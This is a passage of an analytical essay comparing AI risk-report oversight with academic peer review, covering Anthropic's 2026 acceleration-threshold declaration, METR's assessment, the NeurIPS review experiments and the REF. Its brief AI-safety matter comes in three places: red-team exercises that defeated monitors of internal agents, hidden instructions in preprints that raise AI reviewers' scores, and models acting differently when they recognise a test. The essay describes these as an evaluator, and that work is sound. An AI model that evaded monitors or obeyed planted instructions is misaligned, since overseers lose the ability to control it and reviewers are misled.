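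This makes a safety decision depend heavily on a composite index again, despite the weaknesses of such indices. A steeper line shows faster progress only if a point represents about as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down. The result also depends on the comparison period. Suppose the index rose by an average of 10 points a year before October 2025, by 12 a year in its fastest sustained stretch before then, and by 19 a year since. Progress is then 1.9 times the earlier average but only about 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate, which is the one Anthropic's policy uses for comparison.

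METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The interviews revealed that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers and little from AI working alone, which the index could not show.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers would have to be for progress to double. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute one unit and computing power still does, doubling the total from 2 to 4 requires 3 units from methods, which must therefore improve three times as fast. The figure is lower if methods started with a larger share, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

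Better methods in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

If the computing power follows its old trend, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she raises the estimate to about 10. That is close to the 12 that staff reported, but it doesn't confirm their answers. She calls the estimate very uncertain, and small changes to her assumptions alter it substantially. For example, if the exponent on labour is two thirds instead of one half, the labour needed for a 2.5-fold improvement in methods falls from 6.25 times to about 4.

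### The declaration of November 2026

Anthropic announced its conclusion in its prospectus as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In early November, it amended the prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a second amendment on 10 November, in which the company said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

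| Date in 2026 | Document | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk report | Risk from automated research very low |
| August | Risk report, public version | Risk low; speed-up below 2 |
| August | Risk report, private version | Speed-up just below 2, but possibly more |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
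| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold |

Zinner notes that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up had already been rising. Mowshowitz recalls a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model.

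The strongest argument for judgement is that it let Anthropic act on a forecast. A test can only measure what an existing model does, and the result may come too late if the next model is already in training. METR's and Anthropic's researchers also saw evidence about training methods and possible bottlenecks that no benchmark covers. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so someone who had read only one report might have formed the wrong view.

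However, the judges had interests of their own. Meeting the threshold brings obligations that slow a company down, which is a reason to delay declaring it met, but rapid progress is also worth advertising in a prospectus. Outsiders can't tell how these opposing incentives balanced. The policy also leaves a lot of room between "plausibly above 2" in August and "met" in November, because it has no rule for when uncertainty should lead to a declaration. METR's estimate could have supported either answer, since its range runs from well below 2 to well above it.

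It is also unclear how much the declaration changed. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that Anthropic plans to make its models much harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it meets the threshold. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. But techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month on 26 October, before the company declared the threshold met. The formal threshold therefore did not trigger the delay, though worry about faster progress may well have caused it.

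The same critic objects that no outsider knew the original date or will see the new one. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod inquiry

Anthropic's reports resemble safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it described its process for judging safeguards as "inspired by safety case methodologies".

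The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from the British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. The aircraft, which had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork documenting that belief, and missed the dangers it was supposed to find. He recommended shorter documents, and proposed calling them risk cases so that writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety.

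Anthropic's February report partly shared this fault. Its conclusion was probably right, but the evidence in the report did not establish it, and Anthropic planned to revise the argument while keeping the conclusion. What happened later was less like the Nimrod case, because Anthropic eventually reached a conclusion that was unwelcome in at least some respects. A 186-page document is also much longer than Haddon-Cave wanted.

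One way to keep a risk report from becoming mere paperwork is to attack the systems that its argument relies on. METR lists two such exercises from 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. In the other, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Getting past a monitor shows that a premise of the company's argument is false, which a reviewer who only checks the report's reasoning could miss.

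### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and data. METR's 11-week assessment was a separate project that began earlier, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment is still the best preview of what embedded evaluators could do. Reviewers had much less access under the older arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

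Outside reviewers who have access to a company's evidence may still be unable to publish it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

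His argument is reasonable when applied to publication, but it doesn't explain why a second outside group shouldn't see the evidence. A government body or a rival team of evaluators could read the full report in confidence and say whether it agrees. Without that, readers have to trust METR, and many will remember only its headline figure. AP (2026), for example, opened its story by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, without giving the range of 1.3 to 3.

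Evaluators who spend months in one company may also come to share its assumptions, as OpenAI's behaviour team may have done with ChatGPT's warmth. Rotating them between companies would help prevent this and let them compare one company with another. They could also check promises such as the delayed training run, since they would see when it started.

### Oversight as inquiry

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, assumes that every measure will decay once developers have reason to satisfy it. It recommends that regulators and auditors watch their own instruments for signs of failure, including scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains that don't match real-world results. Each major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, so it would lapse unless someone showed that it still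 worked. Evaluators with different incentives would do the reviews.

Under the proposal, an institution whose test fails should not only replace it but also ask which of its own assumptions made the test look adequate. Anthropic did some of this when it went beyond asking whether a model could replace a junior researcher and began to ask how fast research was progressing, which is closer to the danger. METR had pressed Anthropic on this point in May.

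The essay's explanation of why measures become less reliable is less convincing. It describes models as learning from an evaluation while it is under way, but an ordinary test leaves a model unchanged. Models mostly adapt when developers use the results to train or select them, so keeping a measure out of training can help. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, but that is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

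The essay favours procedures over predetermined numbers because people can adapt a procedure when a measure proves inadequate. Anthropic's experience shows a drawback of this flexibility. A company can keep refining its questions while its models improve, and nothing in the inquiry obliges it to stop. A sunset clause could address this if it included a default. For example, if Anthropic's tests had lapsed when models saturated them, the stronger safeguards could have applied automatically until the company persuaded outside reviewers that it did not yet need them.

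## Peer review and narrative assessment of research: the same remedies outside AI

Anthropic's regular risk reports date only from February 2026, so there has been little time to see how such reports change once their writers know what reviewers want. Academia has used the same remedies for longer. Conferences and journals have relied on expert review for decades, and since 2014 British universities have competed for funding by submitting written accounts of what their research achieved.

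### Why researchers turned against journal rankings

The Journal Impact Factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. According to DORA's *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*, it began as a tool to help librarians choose journals to buy. Funders and universities then used it to judge the researchers who published in those journals. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen recalls writing philosophy that bored him because he wanted to move up such rankings.

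A journal's average citation count is a poor guide to any one article, because a few articles attract most of the citations. If one article in ten has 91 citations and the other nine have one each, the average is 10, but no article has close to 10 citations. The declaration adds that citation habits differ between fields, that editors can manipulate the average, and that outsiders can't see the data used to calculate it.

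The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) began at a meeting of journal editors and publishers in December 2012. It asks institutions to stop using journal-based metrics to judge individual articles or to decide whom to hire, promote or fund. It still accepts metrics for single articles, but wants committees to read the work and consider qualitative evidence, such as influence on policy. More than 25,000 individuals and organisations have signed it, according to DORA, though signing is weak evidence of how a committee decides.

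The body that funded English universities commissioned *The Metric Tide*, a review published in 2015. The review concluded that metrics should support expert judgement and not replace it, according to Chemistry World's *Review calls for responsible use of metrics in UK research*. On the LSE Impact Blog (2015), the review's chair described a framework for responsible metrics and 20 recommendations for universities, funders, publishers and researchers. Both proposals give more weight to experts and less to numbers, so their success depends on how reliable the experts are.

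### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested the consistency of its peer review by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions. Usually at least three reviewers score each paper, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends a decision. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed the 2014 experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the later one in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

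| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |

A different set of reviewers would therefore have replaced about half the accepted papers. The committees still agreed more often than they would have by chance. If each had accepted 22.7% of papers at random in 2021, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35% of the papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the other's choices.

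The small improvement between the two years is probably not real. The 2021 figure includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and it counts them as agreements. Without them, the rate of disagreement rises to 26.6%. But submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, and review had not become noticeably noisier, contrary to what many researchers believed.

Many of the disagreements concerned papers near the borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that a committee had marked as open to change, disagreement fell to 16%. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers to highlight at the conference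 and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 review scores from 2014 to find where the noise came from. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality + leniency + personal opinion

Quality, the part of a score that all of a paper's reviewers share, had a variance of 1.28. Leniency, one reviewer's generosity towards every paper, had a variance of 0.24, and personal opinion, one reviewer's particular view of one paper, had a variance of 1.27. After a correction for leniency, half of the variation in a single score came from personal opinion, the same split as at the start of the V + E example.

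Averaging the scores of three independent reviewers should cut the variance from personal opinion to a third. The average scores of two committees would then have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75. The measured correlation was only 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, so the variance attributed to quality (1.28) may include errors shared by reviewers on the same committee. The 2021 correlation was already 0.58 before authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers, so those steps hardly helped.

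*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise at another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025. With three reviewers per paper, its simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real NeurIPS committees did in 2021.

Agreement alone wouldn't prove the reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, so they compared the 2014 scores with later citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but struggled to identify strong ones.

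Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, so the contrast may exaggerate the reviewers' weakness. The check also relies on citations, the kind of measure whose influence expert review was supposed to limit. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations are a flawed measure of influence.

They also warn that the number of papers at top conferences is becoming a measure of a researcher's quality, and that companies have begun to use it in performance reviews. Each acceptance is an expert judgement, but a manager who counts acceptances is using a metric, and a very noisy one for a young researcher with only a few papers. Counting acceptances is relocation, because the manager no longer has to read the work.

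### Attempts to influence AI-assisted reviewers

Some reviewers now use language models to help judge papers, and some authors have tried to influence the models. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found hidden instructions in 18 preprints, many of them requests for a favourable AI review. Controlled experiments have shown that such instructions can raise ratings.

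Persuasive wording is harder to police than hidden text, which is fairly easy to ban and to look for. In one experiment, researchers rewrote papers without changing their scientific content, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Human reviewers also like clear writing, but the same research found that AI reviews resembled one another more than human reviews did, so wording that raises one AI reviewer's score may raise the scores of many. If a conference used AI reviewers widely, its committees might agree more often while all making the same mistakes.

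### Impact case studies

The largest trial of narrative assessment has been the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which grades research at British universities and helps decide their funding. One part assesses impact, meaning the effect of research outside universities. Few numbers can show that a historian changed a museum or that a medical trial changed a guideline, so universities submit case studies of a few pages that describe the research, its effects and the supporting evidence. Panels of academics and outside experts grade the case studies from one star to four.

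Kerridge reports in *Strong case study in a large submission could bring in £2 million* that impact counted for 20% of the total mark in 2014 and 25% in 2021. Collett (2024) calculated in *What is the value of four star REF outputs* that a top-graded case study earned about £110,000 a year in medicine, science and engineering, and about £60,000 in the social sciences, arts and humanities. If funding stays level, those amounts would total about £880,000 and £480,000 over the eight years for which the 2021 grades will probably count.

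The sums vary widely because the required number of case studies rises more slowly than the number of staff, so each case study is worth more in a large department. Collett suggests that departments submitting more than 100 researchers might concentrate on getting top grades for their case studies, while smaller ones might do better to concentrate on publications. The funding formula affects where universities put their effort, even though experts award the grades.

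Universities put more work into case studies when money depended on them. Times Higher Education's *REF 2014* reports that a case study took about 30 days and cost a median of £7,500 to produce, compared with five days in a pilot with no funding at stake. Many institutions admitted to more than ten rewrites. For the 2021 exercise, edCentral's *Universities spent average of £3 million each on 2021 REF* puts the cost of preparing impact statements at £141 million, nearly six times the £24 million cost of panellists' time. However, *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*, from the national funding body UKRI, says the vast majority of respondents to a survey of the research community thought the exercise's benefits outweighed its costs.

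### What the winning case studies had in common

In *Writing impact case studies* (2020), Reichard, Reed and colleagues tested whether writing style might have affected the 2014 REF grades. The REF did not publish grades for individual case studies, but the researchers could work out some of them where every case study in a department's submission had received the same grade. They compared the language of 124 top-graded case studies with that of 93 graded one or two stars. They also read 85 high-scoring and 90 low-scoring case studies closely for content.

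| Feature | High-scoring | Low-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Specific benefits, with evidence | 84% | 32% |
| Clear link between the research and the claimed impact | 97% | 50% |
| Generally good supporting evidence | 82% | 7% |
| Inappropriate use of adjectives | 20% | 38% |

The largest differences concern evidence, which suggests that the panels mostly followed the rules on what to reward. The people who coded the texts seem to have known the grades, since one of their questions was what might explain a high or low score. Knowing the grades could have made them judge the high-scoring texts more generously. A computed reading-ease score, which doesn't depend on the coders' judgement, showed a smaller difference, 30.9 against 27.5 on a scale of 100.

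High-scoring texts also had more subheadings and more causal words such as "because". They often simplified the path from research to result and expressed less uncertainty than academic writing usually does. Reichard and colleagues don't claim that these features caused the grades, and their sample was under 3% of all case studies. But if writers come to believe that expressing doubt lowers their grades, they will stop doing it, and narrative will lose one of its main advantages over a score. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about the Nimrod safety case.

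Universities had already invested heavily in writing assistance. Reichard and colleagues published their findings partly to help those that couldn't afford it. That is fairer, but it also teaches everyone the style that earns high grades. A good adviser may improve the substance too, such as by telling a researcher to collect proof that a policy worked. The grades can't show how much of an improvement came from better evidence and how much from better presentation.

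The REF also shows why narratives need evidence that judges can check. In 2014, departments submitted a separate statement of their general approach to impact. Times Higher Education reports that many panel members thought these statements added little, partly because departments did not have to support their claims. The 2021 exercise dropped these statements and based the impact grade entirely on case studies.

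Language models may soon make polished writing easy to produce. LSE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* allows staff to use AI for first drafts of case studies. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* describes a survey of nearly 400 academics and other staff, in which only 23% supported using generative AI to develop case studies, though this was the most popular of the proposed uses. If every university can produce fluent text, style will distinguish their submissions less, and panels will have more reason to check the evidence.

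### Narrative CVs

Some research funders have tried assessing applicants with narrative CVs, in which researchers explain their contributions in prose instead of listing publications and citation counts. *Implementing Narrative CVs*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), explains that conventional assessment favours people with conventional careers and can disadvantage those with caring duties. In a narrative CV, an applicant can explain a gap in publications or describe useful work that produced no paper.

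DORA's *Narrative CVs* reports that some reviewers keep applying traditional criteria even when the funder explicitly warns them not to. A reviewer may think those criteria suit a particular project, or may resent the funder for telling academics how to define quality. This resembles application capture, because the form has changed but the old measure still affects the reviewer's judgment. RoRI recommends that funders choose and brief the panel's chair carefully and give reviewers live instruction.

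It is hard to tell whether narrative CVs change who gets funded, because funders often change several things at once. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) introduced its format in 2022 together with individual voting, a single numerical scale and the option of drawing lots between equally good proposals. A change in who won grants after 2022 could have come from any of these reforms. SNSF's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* found broad appetite for reform and called for clearer expectations about the CV. The panel's assessment still ends in a number, although by allowing lots the SNSF acknowledges that experts can't separate proposals of nearly equal merit.

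Luxembourg's national research fund, FNR, surveyed applicants and reviewers from 2021 to 2023. Surveys can show whether people like the narrative CV, but reviewers who like it may still be swayed by a famous journal. Observing panels is a better test of whether they are. *RoRI NARRATIVES project* (Varga and Kaltenbrunner, 2025) describes a study that observed panel meetings at three European funders, interviewed reviewers and read a sample of the CVs. It followed two successive rounds, which matters because applicants and reviewers may behave differently once the format is familiar.

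Narrative CVs also make more work for reviewers, who can compare standard CVs quickly by looking at the same lines in each. *Narrative CVs in Grant Peer Review*, a study of a Dutch funder, describes how the new format disrupts these routines. Reviewers have to decide how to compare, for instance, a public database with a series of papers. The format is partly meant to prompt that extra thought, but a panel with hundreds of applications may not have time for it.

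Narrative assessment can also replace one bias with another. DORA (2024) notes that many observers worry that it rewards writing skill and a willingness to present oneself in the best light. The University of Cambridge warns reviewers to be careful about superlatives. Luxembourg's fund has trained applicants every year but has given reviewers less formal support, partly for lack of resources. Applicants may therefore learn to write persuasively faster than reviewers learn to discount persuasive writing.

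### The economics of subjective evaluation

Subjective evaluation can reward tasks that the employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model can't measure. A head teacher who regularly visits a classroom can reward a teacher for encouraging curiosity, even though no test measures it. An impact panel can reward a change in museum practice that citation counts wouldn't record.

The same freedom allows favouritism. A judge who prefers friends, familiar methods or famous universities can present that preference as an opinion about quality, and there is no agreed figure to check it against. An independent report published by UKRI lists bias towards established names and institutions among the known problems of peer review. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers to reduce this bias, but a CV or an impact case study necessarily reveals whose work it describes.

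Subjective evaluation also gives people a reason to put effort into influencing the evaluator instead of doing the work being evaluated, which economists call influence activity. Suppose one more rewrite raises a case study's chance of a top grade, instead of a grade that earns nothing, by two percentage points. In the arts, where a top grade is worth about £480,000, that rewrite is worth about £9,600, more than a whole case study typically cost in 2014. The university gains, but the public may gain nothing, because the grades only determine how a budget is divided. If every university pays for the rewrite, they may all end up with much the same share as before.

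Influence activity occurred even in the NeurIPS experiment. The organisers asked authors to answer both sets of reviews independently, but for 50 papers the authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher average score, where they thought a reply was more likely to help. A panel can reduce such effort by limiting submissions and replies, but it will then sometimes miss an explanation that would have corrected a mistake.

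### Limits of the comparison with AI evaluation

An AI evaluator can ask a model the same question a hundred times, then change one detail and try again. A REF panel can't run an experiment to see whether a government would have changed its policy without the research. Expert review of AI can therefore be more reliable than the REF, provided the experts examine the system itself and not only the developer's description of it.

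Developers can also adapt much faster than universities. Universities had seven years between the 2014 and 2021 REF exercises to study what the panels liked. A developer that trains a model on rubric scores can get thousands of judgements in a single training run. Academic experience therefore probably understates how quickly AI systems could come to satisfy a fixed set of expert criteria.

The NeurIPS disagreement rates shouldn't be applied directly to AI safety reviews. Conference reviewers choose among many acceptable papers for limited places, so much of their disagreement concerns small differences in merit. Safety reviewers looking for one specific danger might agree more often. They may also be less independent, since an AI company can control what they see and publish, whereas NeurIPS chooses its own reviewers.

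Accepting a weak conference paper also does less harm than approving a dangerous model, and rival researchers can correct the paper later. In its 2014 experiment, NeurIPS accepted any paper that either of two committees wanted, which let in 65 of the 166. If it had required both committees to agree, it would have accepted 22. A developer using two panels to decide whether to approve a potentially dangerous model would have good reason to require both to agree, even if this delayed some safe models.
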